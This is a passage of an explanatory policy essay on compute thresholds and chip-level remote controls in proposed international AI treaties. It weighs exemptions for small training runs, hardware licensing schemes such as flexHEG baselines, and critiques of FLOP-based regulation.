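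Someone can therefore stay far below 10^22 FLOP and still violate the treaty. Suppose the student's thesis is about a more efficient way to train language models, and she tests it on tiny models that need only 10^19 FLOP each. None of her runs requires approval, but if the method also works on larger models, the treaty may prohibit her from researching, publishing or teaching it. A student who uses ten times as much compute to detect tumours in scans would not face these restrictions. The exemption from the training rules could therefore help machine-learning researchers very little, even though their experiments are often small.

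Enforcement of the research rules would also cover people whose chips nobody monitors. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The list of approved techniques helps only above 10^22 FLOP, where inspectors see the training code. Below that, the treaty depends on researchers obeying the law or colleagues reporting those who don't.

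In its post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that the world would be taking two gambles. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty starts. The second is that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with whatever methods people discover illegally afterwards. The exemption for small runs depends on the second gamble, which gets riskier each year if some researchers evade the research ban.

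### Carve-outs for safe uses

A low threshold covers many projects unrelated to superintelligence. Under the draft, the technical body can authorise exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It may allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under its oversight, or presume approval for a class of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. With presumed approval, a hospital's developers could expect permission unless there was a reason to refuse it.

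These exceptions would be easier to police than the American exemption for recommender systems, because inspectors would already have access to the code and data and could see whether a "medical" model was really a general chatbot. But developers could rely on them less, because the draft says only that the body may authorise exceptions, and the governing council could veto any of them. Until the body acted, a company training a driving system would be treated the same as one training a chatbot.

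The carve-outs would have to cover many systems. The European Commission leaves a speech-transcription model out of its general-purpose rules even at 10^24 FLOP, but the same model would be at the very edge of the draft's ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it should not apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

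### How long 16 chips take

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. An H100 performs about 1.978 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 16 chips perform

16 × (1.978 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second,

and they reach 10^22 FLOP in

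10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days.

In 16-bit format, every time doubles:

| Training total | What the draft says | 16 H100s, 8-bit | 16 H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring above this | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | ban on post-training older models above this | 73 days | 146 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | ban on all training above this | about 730 days | about 4 years |

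The chip limit therefore supports the ban much better than it supports the approval requirement. Exceeding 10^24 FLOP on 16 unmonitored chips would take two years, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls unprecedentedly long and thinks others might detect. Exceeding 10^22 FLOP would take only a week or two. The student could do it by leaving her run going over a long holiday, and nothing about the chips would alert anyone, especially since inspectors would struggle to find clusters this small.

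The number format affects who is exempt. Suppose two groups each train on 16 H100s for ten days at 50% utilisation. The group using 16-bit numbers performs about 6.8 × 10^21 operations and needs no approval, while the group using 8-bit numbers performs about 1.4 × 10^22 and needs approval. If the treaty said only "10^22 FLOP", the second group could argue that an 8-bit operation counts as half an operation and that its run was also exempt.

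A good reason to reject that argument is that the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token applies in every format. The 8-bit group has therefore trained either a larger model or the same model on more data. If its operations counted for half, it could train a model with twice as many parameters, or use twice as much text, and stay below the same threshold.

The draft deals with this by counting either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one, and a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two, although the draft doesn't give the conversion. Developers can't lower their count by choosing a different format, but they have to know the rule before they start. The Commission's guidelines, which count every operation once, would give a 32-bit run half the total it would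 have under the treaty.

The limit on hardware avoids most of this trouble, because 16 H100s count as 16 whichever format their owner uses.

### The objection that larger runs have been safe

Many people will find these thresholds absurdly low. When the draft appeared, the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the level at which the draft bans training, and none had caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s would need around 2,000 years to do that much computation in 16-bit format. A tenfold improvement in methods would cut this to about 200 years. A critic who thought it enough for an unmonitored cluster to need about 50 years to match the frontier could therefore set the limit at 64 chips instead of 16.

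This calculation sets the danger point at the frontier, whereas the draft sets it at 10^24 FLOP. In 8-bit format at 50% utilisation, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so anyone who accepts the ban at that level has good reason to reject the larger cluster. The disagreement over cluster size therefore comes from a disagreement about the ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that the frontier models of the time were not dangerous in the relevant sense, but argues that the dangerous level lies an unknown distance above them and that better methods will let smaller runs achieve more. Scher and colleagues therefore describe the gap between the ban and the frontier as a buffer. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a 500-fold gap would close in five to six years, or sooner if progress were faster, as the institute believes it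 recently has been.

The strength of this argument depends on how well the ban on research works. If it worked perfectly, methods would not change, and the safety record of much larger runs would be good evidence that runs of 10^25 FLOP were safe too. The case for a threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP is strongest if researchers are likely to keep making progress in secret, or if governments are likely to take years to agree. The critic is right that a clean record is some evidence of safety, but it covers only the methods used in those runs, and the treaty also has to deal with other methods.

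The draft also lets anyone use 10^22 FLOP to train an old, openly released model further without asking. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is enough for another 24 billion tokens, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The result could be far more capable than any model trained from scratch with 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept this because so many model weights are already public that nobody could stop people from using them, whereas a treaty could still prevent large modifications. They observe that models trained with 10^22 FLOP have been innocuous, but that is weak evidence about old frontier models given another 10^22 FLOP of training.

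One reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post pointed out that its thresholds are far lower than those in existing law. The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. Developers who cross the EU or California threshold take on extra duties but may still train the model. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility rather than safety. The institute's staff agreed that they hoped to add safety analysis, but they don't claim that governments are ready to accept the result.

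Another reader thought the treaty should focus on what governments can enforce. If a superintelligence needed only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in little more than a day at its rated 16-bit speed, no authority could police the threshold, and a plan that depended on policing it would fail. This is a serious problem for a purely precautionary approach, because the same uncertainty that justifies 10^22 FLOP could justify 10^20. The draft sets its threshold well above 10^20 partly to leave hobbyists alone, which is a reason based on the rule's burden and not on where the danger begins.

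### Other treaty proposals

Most people who want a treaty against superintelligence would exempt much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and finds that four specify compute thresholds. Those four, all from 2025, are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a book-length essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

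| Proposal | Training exempt from the lower tier of duties | Training banned | Speed exempt from the lower tier of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | up to 10^22 FLOP | above 10^24 FLOP | up to 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | up to 10^25 FLOP | above 10^27 FLOP | up to 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | up to 10^25 FLOP | above 10^27 FLOP | up to 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |
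| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | above 10^25 FLOP | no figure |

The figures for Miotti and Al Ramiah are as reported by Koopmanschap and Barten, who class the lower tier in both Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals as licensing. But in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks developers above 10^25 FLOP to calculate and report their compute, and proposes separate licences that depend on a model's capabilities. Under his scheme, a small developer might therefore avoid the reporting duty but still need a licence for an unusually capable model.

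Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would both exempt the student from their compute-based duties, because she falls below their thresholds by a factor of almost 1,000. Her 16 chips would need about 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, even in 8-bit format at 50% utilisation.

Much of the gap between the limits Aguirre and Scher propose comes from how much each expects a compute limit to accomplish. Aguirre wants his cap of 10^27 FLOP to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and it was higher than the training compute of any model when he wrote. For less extreme systems he relies on licensing and on strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. He doubts that a compute limit could prevent dangerous human-level systems unless it were "quite low". Scher and colleagues want to stop AI before it can automate AI research, so on Aguirre's reasoning they need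 a much lower limit.

Aguirre also proposes a safe harbour for systems that use little compute. Their developers could escape strict liability by making a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe. This would protect them only from strict liability claims, and only after a legal process. It wouldn't stop anyone from disabling their chips.

Yet all four proposals include some form of remote restriction. Koopmanschap and Barten list kill switches among the measures in three of them. For the fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, they list offline licensing, under which chips stop or slow down unless they receive new licences. That proposal's ban at 10^25 FLOP defines which runs are illegal, but doesn't by itself guarantee that a chip doing a legal run of 10^20 FLOP will get its next licence.

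## The case for a guaranteed minimum built into the chips

A legal exemption for small runs is little use to someone whose chips stop because a licence failed to arrive. Some engineers who design remote controls for chips have therefore suggested building the exemption into the hardware. This could work only if the controls include something on the chip that can tell a small job from a large one.

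### Offline licensing

An authority can't reliably stop a distant chip by sending it a signal, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the message (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). Designers therefore prefer offline licensing, in which the chip stops unless new licences arrive. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version meant for existing chips.

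In his design, a licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace everything a chip does. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, holds a matching public key, which exposes any forged or altered licence. The procedure has four steps:

1. When the chip starts up, the firmware looks for a stored licence that names this chip, has a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any licence used before.
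2. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The owner uses the chip normally while the meter counts down with every clock cycle.
4. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If there is none, the chip displays an error message and does no more work until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so it would use them up in just under a week. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can collect licences by email and load them by hand. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware update could add the mechanism to existing chips within a year, although someone with physical access and expensive equipment might still defeat it.

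The meter measures little more than time in use. A single chip in an office uses up its licences as fast as one of 100,000 chips training a frontier model, and the procedure has no exemption for the office. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because he wanted only to switch chips on or off, without finer control over what they do. He also suggests that regulators could hold back licences more broadly if someone found very dangerous capabilities in a frontier system. The doctoral student with 16 H100s could then lose the use of her chips because of a model she had nothing to do with.

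She might protect herself by storing several months of licences. But Petrie counts stockpiling as an attack on the system, because it would let owners carry on after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. He suggests that regulators demand proof that an owner has used the old licences before granting more.

Ansari describes a gentler scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its computing performance. This is a kind of guaranteed minimum, but it still does not depend on how many chips are working together. A data centre of 10,000 chips would keep the computing power of 100 chips, while a chip used on its own would become nearly useless.

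### Rules for everyone, or decisions about someone

A more elaborate design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), could make that distinction. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part report on it, and Petrie and colleagues wrote the introductory part. A flexHEG adds a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If somebody tries to open it, the enclosure erases the device's secret keys, and its makers could also design it to destroy the chip.

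Guarantee processors on different chips can exchange encrypted messages that nobody can forge, so together they can determine a job's size. They can also enforce a ruleset, such as a ban on using more than a certain number of FLOP to train a model unless it passes a safety test. The authority can change the rules by software update.

The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), distinguishes two ways of using this power. Under ruleset-based enforcement, every device applies the same published rules automatically. Under discretionary enforcement, some party can choose to restrict a particular user's devices, for example by refusing to renew their licences.

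A small user would usually be better off under a ruleset. If the published rules restrict only training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the student can see that her run is far below the limit and start without giving her name or getting approval. Aarne and Petrie think a mature system of this kind might let most AI chips go largely untracked, since the devices would enforce the rules wherever they were. Some inspections would remain, because no enclosure is perfectly tamper-proof.

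Under discretionary enforcement, an authority decides whether her chips keep working. It may refuse a licence because of a failed audit or a report of theft, but it could also refuse because it dislikes her research or has mislaid her application. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a device accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect her from one hostile government, but not from an agreement among governments. It also wouldn't help if an office lost her paperwork and she had no practical way of applying elsewhere.

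Authorities will probably still want some discretion. A device can count operations but can't detect how people use the results. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in computer systems, which defenders and attackers would use in the same way. No ruleset could tell the two groups apart, so a government worried about attackers would want the power to act against particular people.

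A ruleset also poses its own risk to small users. The designers would give each version of the rules an expiry date, perhaps three months away, to make owners install updates. If the states in charge failed to agree on a new version or an extension, every device could lock at once, including a student's.

### A floor under the rules

Aarne and Petrie therefore also propose a set of baseline rules that a device falls back on when its licence or ruleset expires. These rules would be more restrictive than the ordinary ones, but the authority couldn't remove them. They would always allow computation on small clusters, and they could also allow particular workloads that an authority had approved.

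The allowance for small clusters would cover any computation. A device would have to confirm that it belongs to a small enough group of chips and that the group's network connection to the outside world is slow enough. Without the second condition, somebody could join 1,000 small clusters into a large one. As long as both conditions hold, the device doesn't need to check whether a student is training a language model or simulating the weather, so she can use her chips without revealing what she runs on them.

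An authority could also sign a specific workload as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. Devices would then allow it permanently in clusters of any size, including those too large for the small-cluster allowance. Petrie and colleagues add that authorities could sign common scientific simulations. Most chips that only run finished models might then, by design, work without a licence, and only people developing new models would need to apply for one.

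Approving models one at a time would help a hospital more than a student researcher. The hospital runs the same diagnostic model every day and would be safe once somebody had signed it. The student is making a model that doesn't exist yet, so an approval tied to one specific model can't cover it. Even the hospital would probably need a new approval each time it retrained its model.

Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights. Aarne and Petrie point out that if any computation is permissible at a small enough scale, nobody can use the chips to censor small models everywhere. A state or company that disliked a small model's output could ask websites to remove the model, but it couldn't make every device stop running it.

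The baseline would also change how governments bargain. If hospitals and businesses could keep running approved models after a ruleset expired, a deadlock over the next version would do much less damage. Governments might then agree to let a majority set the rules, because they could fall back on the baseline if they lost a vote. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy the major powers, which would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

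A baseline covers less than the legal exemptions in Europe and America, but its protection is much firmer. It guarantees only that the chip itself won't block the student's work. A legislature could still ban that work, the police could still seize her server, and a cloud company could still close her account.

### How large the minimum should be

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second of the report's three parts, say that the guaranteed minimum is hard to set. If it is too high, the authority loses much of its power to govern, and if it is too low, owners might as well have no guarantee. None of the parts gives a number, but the report suggests matching the amount of computing power that malicious people could get anyway.

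Suppose a criminal group could quietly buy 50 gaming cards, each a fifth as fast as an H100 for AI work. The group would have the computing power of ten H100s, and locks on data-centre chips would not affect it. Locking a university's ten H100s would therefore do little to stop criminals, so by this standard the baseline should be around ten H100s. Petrie and colleagues accept that some very small computations could be dangerous, but they consider restrictions at that scale "practically always largely futile".

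This "available anyway" standard avoids the hardest question in the debate over thresholds, which is how much compute it takes to build something dangerous. An investigator can apply it by studying the market for gaming cards and old servers, which requires no knowledge of superintelligence.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the limit by estimated danger instead. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise it, using tests of what models can do. The panel could lower the limit when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed. It would keep a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The paper proposes a cap on large training runs, but the same method could set an exemption for small ones.

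A limit based on danger tends to fall over time because better training methods let people do more with the same chips, while a limit based on what anybody can obtain tends to rise because gaming cards get faster. If the next generation of cards doubled in speed, the criminal group's 50 cards would match 20 H100s, and the exemption would grow under the available-anyway standard just as the expert panel was considering a smaller one. A minimum that nobody can lower works with a rising standard, because chipmakers can build a higher minimum into new chips, but it works poorly with a limit that is expected to be cut every few years.

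A regulator could also draw the line wherever it is easiest to administer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that concentrating on frontier developers, who may train on over 100,000 H100s, is more feasible and more desirable than concentrating on the many start-ups and academics who use AI chips. A regulator that cared only about its workload might exempt everyone with fewer than 5,000 chips. The available-anyway standard wouldn't allow that, since a terrorist group could hardly buy 5,000 H100s unnoticed.

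The available-anyway standard has two weaknesses. First, what people can obtain depends partly on policy. If governments registered old AI chips, recalled some of them and restricted gaming cards, people could obtain less, and the standard would justify a smaller exemption. Second, the standard fits deliberate misuse better than accidents. A criminal who finds one supply closed may look for another, but a careless researcher whose server stops will probably give up or ask for permission. Restricting the researcher's chips could therefore prevent an accident even if criminals had plenty of gaming cards. Scher and colleagues worry about researchers who mean no harm, which is one reason they might reject the futility argument.

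### A server whose licence has lapsed

Suppose the student uses one of her group's two servers, with eight H100s, for a 14-day training run in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation. The run comes to

8 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 1,209,600 ≈ 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

Her last licence runs out on day ten, with four days of work left. The regulator has stopped issuing licences in her country because of a diplomatic dispute.

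Under Petrie's offline licensing, all eight chips stop. She keeps the last copy of the model she saved to disk but can't continue until the dispute ends. Under the RAND scheme that Ansari describes, the chips keep running at 1% of their normal speed, so the remaining four days of work take more than a year.

Under a flexHEG regime with a baseline, the guarantee processors fall back on the minimum rules when the licence lapses. They verify that eight chips are working together and that the server's connection to the rest of the university is slow enough. If the baseline allows clusters of eight, she finishes on time, apart from any delay in restarting. If it allows only four and the model fits in the memory of four chips, she can restart on half the server and finish in about eight days.

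| What happens when the licence lapses | Time to do the last four days' work |
|---|---|
| Chips stop | no progress until a new licence arrives |
| Chips fall to 1% of normal performance | about 400 days |
| Baseline allows clusters of four chips | about 8 days |
| Baseline allows clusters of eight chips | 4 days |

The limit on outside connections would probably not affect her. If her model has one billion parameters, the run uses about 640 billion tokens. At two bytes per token, the server reads about one megabyte of text per second. Saving a full copy of the model, perhaps 15 gigabytes, every hour adds about four megabytes per second. One proposal that Ansari mentions would limit communication outside an authorised group of chips to less than one gigabyte per second, which is up to 200 times what she needs. A colleague training on uncompressed video could reach such a limit much sooner.

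She would be worse off if her run used both servers. Under a baseline of eight chips, she would have to break the fast connection between the servers and continue on one of them at half speed. Her group might do better never to let an important run depend on more chips than the baseline allows.

### What a chip would have to measure

To apply the small-cluster rule, the device must determine how many chips it is working with, which chips they are and how much data can leave the group. It also needs a trustworthy clock, or another meter, to detect that a licence or ruleset has expired. It doesn't need to count the FLOP in a training run or identify what kind of program is running.

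Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure, encrypted cluster formation, that could provide most of this information. The operator declares which devices will communicate with each other. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, creates a temporary key for the data it will send, and passes that key only to those devices. A chip outside the declared group may receive the data but can't decrypt it. The operator therefore can't declare eight chips and secretly use 80, unless somebody breaks into the devices or carries data between clusters by a permitted route.

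Petrie and Aarne suggest that a device could look up the keys either by asking an external governance system for permission to connect or by consulting a table stored on the device. Only the stored table suits a guaranteed minimum. If eight chips needed the authority's permission to form a cluster, the authority could shut them down by not answering, and the guaranteed minimum would fail in the situation it was designed for.

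The encryption itself seems to need little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100s would take about 3% of a chip's computing power, and encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. These are rough calculations, and dedicated circuits might reduce the overhead.

The complete system does not exist. Ansari rates networking limits that the chips themselves enforce as "speculative", his lowest category. He found no quantitative analysis of how slow the connections between chips would have to be to prevent frontier training without obstructing legitimate scientific computing. He also reports that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A limit of one gigabyte per second, high enough for the student, might therefore do little to stop someone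 from coordinating many exempt clusters.

Security is the other large gap. O'Gara and colleagues say the hardware would need protection against physical attack by well-resourced groups, possibly including governments, and would have to work with the many ways developers wire chips together. Owners would need protection too, because a hidden flaw in the guarantee processor could let a government override the baseline. The flexHEG designers want an open-source design that outsiders can audit, so owners don't have to rely on the authority's word.

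The order of development would also disadvantage small users. Aarne and Petrie say that a baseline would be very hard to include in early versions of flexHEG but "could perhaps be added later". The first chips with remote restriction might therefore come without the guarantee. If an ordinary software update added it, another update could remove it. Petrie and Aarne say that a binding promise about future updates requires a part of the control logic that nobody can modify. Small users who want a real guarantee would do well to insist on such a part before accepting the licensing system.

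### Leaving out gaming cards

The simplest guaranteed minimum is a chip with no remote control. Aarne and Petrie think consumer graphics cards could probably go without remote control, even though the best ones may be fast enough to count as AI chips under a performance threshold. They note that Nvidia's top gaming cards are not dramatically slower at AI work than its data-centre chips and may give more computing power for the money.

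They attach two conditions. Governments or manufacturers should make reasonable efforts to keep the cards from being very useful for large-scale computing, and someone must prevent any one buyer from stockpiling them. A manufacturer might meet the first condition by limiting how fast the cards can exchange data. For the second, authorities could ask distributors for records showing that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers.

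Aarne and Petrie expect stockpiling to be hard to hide. A government or large company that tried to build a frontier cluster from gaming cards would need a substantial share of the world's supply, and the larger the share, the more obvious the effort would be. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would also look for the resulting data centre. Aarne and Petrie observe that major companies don't currently take advantage of the cards' lower cost, for legal and practical reasons.

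O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Conditions on how chips are used therefore need enforcement, though these cases don't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

Aarne and Petrie also have doubts, because criminals could use a few cards to run or adapt an existing model. They expect this to pose little danger as long as flexHEGs protect the most powerful models, because criminals couldn't get those models' weights. That reasoning doesn't apply to the many capable models whose weights are already public.

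Aarne and Petrie also concede that small amounts of computing power might turn out to threaten international security, and that governments would then be tempted to put remote controls into the fastest gaming cards. They think this would come too late to help much. Criminals would use the cards already in people's homes, which would be impractical to recall, so the controls would mostly burden people buying new ones. As a cheaper measure, they suggest a small tax on cards that can run arbitrary software or have fast networking, so that most buyers choose something closer to a games console.

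The exemption for consumer cards strengthens the case for the baseline for data-centre chips. As long as anyone can buy gaming cards equivalent to eight H100s, locking an eight-chip university server mainly inconveniences the university. If governments restricted gaming cards, this argument would weaken as the old cards wore out.

### If small computations become dangerous

Critics of a permanent exemption will object that its designers might misjudge the danger. Someone might find a way to use just eight chips to train a model that can design a pathogen. Governments could pass new laws, but they couldn't withdraw the allowance from millions of devices already in use. The authority would have given up its quickest remedy when it knew least about the risk.

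The best reply is that withdrawing the baseline would be futile. If eight chips are enough to make such a model, so are 40 or 50 gaming cards, and those would keep running. Governments would have to rely on police and intelligence work with or without the baseline. Aarne and Petrie add that the methods that make small runs more capable usually make large runs more capable too. Organisations with far more computing power would stay ahead and could use their better models to develop defences.

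The argument about defences is uncertain. A better model might find a software flaw before an attacker does, but people still have to install the repair, and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute even if a computer designs it in an afternoon. The futility argument doesn't depend on quick defences, but it does require designers to set the level no higher than what malicious people can obtain. It also largely doesn't address the risk of accidents.

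Chipmakers could also build a lower minimum, or none, into new chips. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which Petrie and Aarne cite, suggests that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, so the guarantee in old chips would come to matter less at the frontier. But this helps least in the case critics fear, because a dangerous method that needs only eight chips would still work on old ones.

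A programming error in the baseline could do more damage than a poorly chosen level. Suppose a flaw lets clusters hide their connections to each other. An operator with 1,000 eight-chip servers could then use all 8,000 chips together while every device reported a cluster of eight. The authority could publish a correction but couldn't make owners install it, because an authority that could force changes to the baseline could also abolish it. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside, and it gives designers a strong reason to keep the baseline rules very simple and test them for a long time before making them permanent.

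The futility argument doesn't cover irrevocable approval of workloads. An authority might approve a model for use on any number of chips, and a company could then run it on 50,000. If researchers discovered a year later that the model greatly helped people attack computer networks, the authority could no longer stop those chips from running it. Criminals could never have obtained 50,000 chips on their own, so the authority would have lost control it would otherwise have had. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that people may not learn the full danger of a model until long after its release.

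An authority could reduce this risk by granting permanent approval only to narrow programs, such as a weather simulation or a model that reads X-rays, and giving general-purpose models approvals that expire. A hospital that relied on a general-purpose model would then have to keep applying for renewals, or run the model on a cluster small enough for the baseline.

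## The case against compute exemptions and against remote control

Some critics reject any compute exemption because they think compute is the wrong thing to measure, so any FLOP threshold will burden harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. Other critics object to remote control itself, and no exemption would satisfy them. The two objections are independent, since someone could think FLOP counts are meaningless and still want a way to shut down the largest AI companies' data centres.

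### Doubts about compute as a measure

Sara Hooker makes a detailed case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops language models. She argues that a fixed threshold makes sense only if regulators know how compute relates to risk and can expect that relationship to last, and she thinks neither is true.

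Her evidence includes small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's own laboratory, beat BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker credits cleaner data, training on examples written by stronger models, and tools such as search, which improve ability with little or no extra training compute.

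These comparisons are based on parameter counts, though, and a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^23. So the examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, although Hooker's point about improvements that take little compute doesn't depend on them.

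Her second argument is that scaling laws are a poor guide to when a model will become dangerous. Many of them rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires paying to train a model. Some abilities follow the forecasts well, such as code generation, which has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others improve erratically. Hooker concludes that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over a higher or lower number.

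She contrasts this with medicine, where hospitals can use a fixed birth weight to identify babies who need extra care. The same cut-off keeps working because the distribution of birth weights barely changes from one decade to the next, whereas the relationship between compute and performance changes every year.

A FLOP threshold also does not affect all kinds of work equally. A model needs more compute for each additional language it covers, so a threshold burdens developers who serve many languages more. Biology models need less compute, which is why President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for them. Hooker reports that one of them, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold sixfold without appearing to pose a distinctly new risk. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

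Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws heavily on Hooker's essay, also argues that a model's risk depends on how people use it. A model that searches a historical archive can do little harm, while a similar model that summarises patients' notes could hurt someone. The paper compares measuring AI risk by compute to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage could be going to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

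This is a good reason not to treat small models as safe in every setting, but it only weakly supports making small training runs subject to remote disabling. If a hospital endangers patients by relying on a bad summary, the hospital's regulator can deal with it, and stopping a doctoral student's training run months earlier would be a clumsy way to protect those patients.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in American policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a more economic argument. It contrasts compute thresholds with rules that regulate banks according to their capital. Banks generally want to grow, so they tend to end up above the threshold. Compute is a cost, so AI developers would try to reduce it even without a legal reason to. Ball thinks that if regulators keep raising the compute threshold, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities beneath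 it, and that if regulators leave it alone, it will come to cover much of the industry.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It performed better than earlier models largely because it spent more computation on reasoning before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill.

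A model below a training-compute threshold might perform like one above it if using more computation to run the model can substitute for training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls this a big challenge for compute thresholds, but notes that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it, because performance levels off until researchers find ways to use more. A law could also count the computation used to run a model, but then the same model could be exempt for one user and regulated for another.

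Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Measuring a model wouldn't reveal either problem.

### The reply: compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler wrote partly in response to Hooker. They say her essay lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds, which in their scheme only select models for testing. The developer of a harmless large model would spend some time and money but wouldn't face permanent restrictions. Tested capability and the number of users couldn't replace training compute as the first filter because, unlike compute, neither is known before the model exists.

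Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that replacing thresholds with direct tests of danger, as critics propose, would hurt the start-ups those critics want to protect. Every start-up would have to test every new model, which would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that could not plausibly be dangerous. To address o1, the article suggests counting other kinds of compute, or also covering any model with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. It admits that the second option is "a bit of a fudge".

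This reply is more convincing for models above the threshold, because only those models are tested, and a test can correct the filter's mistakes.

### Regulating companies, capabilities or uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier AI companies instead of their models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The student with 16 H100s could be sure of her exemption before her group bought the chips, because they cost about $500,000, or one two-thousandth of the threshold. She wouldn't need to estimate utilisation or consider number formats, and a longer run wouldn't affect her exemption.

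A spending trigger gives small organisations more certainty than a FLOP threshold, but it would work badly as a limit on remote disabling. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $1 billion buys about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 14 times California's threshold for frontier models. If the trigger were set at that level, a company with few staff could do a very large run and remain exempt. A chip also cannot measure its owner's budget, so the authority would need a list of covered companies and a record of which chips each one held. The authority would then be deciding whose chips to restrict, and small users have most reason to fear that kind of discretion.

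An exemption based on tested capability would track danger more closely than one based on compute, but a student couldn't know whether her model qualified until she had trained it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation. A regulator could reassure the student by publishing a list of model designs and sizes that had always tested as harmless, but the exemption would then depend largely on size again.

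Hooker's own proposal has a similar problem. She would replace fixed thresholds with a risk index that combines several measures, and give extra scrutiny to models in roughly the top 5% to 10% each year. The student's model would almost certainly rank far below that. A start-up with a strong specialised model could be less sure, because its rank would depend on what other developers released that year.

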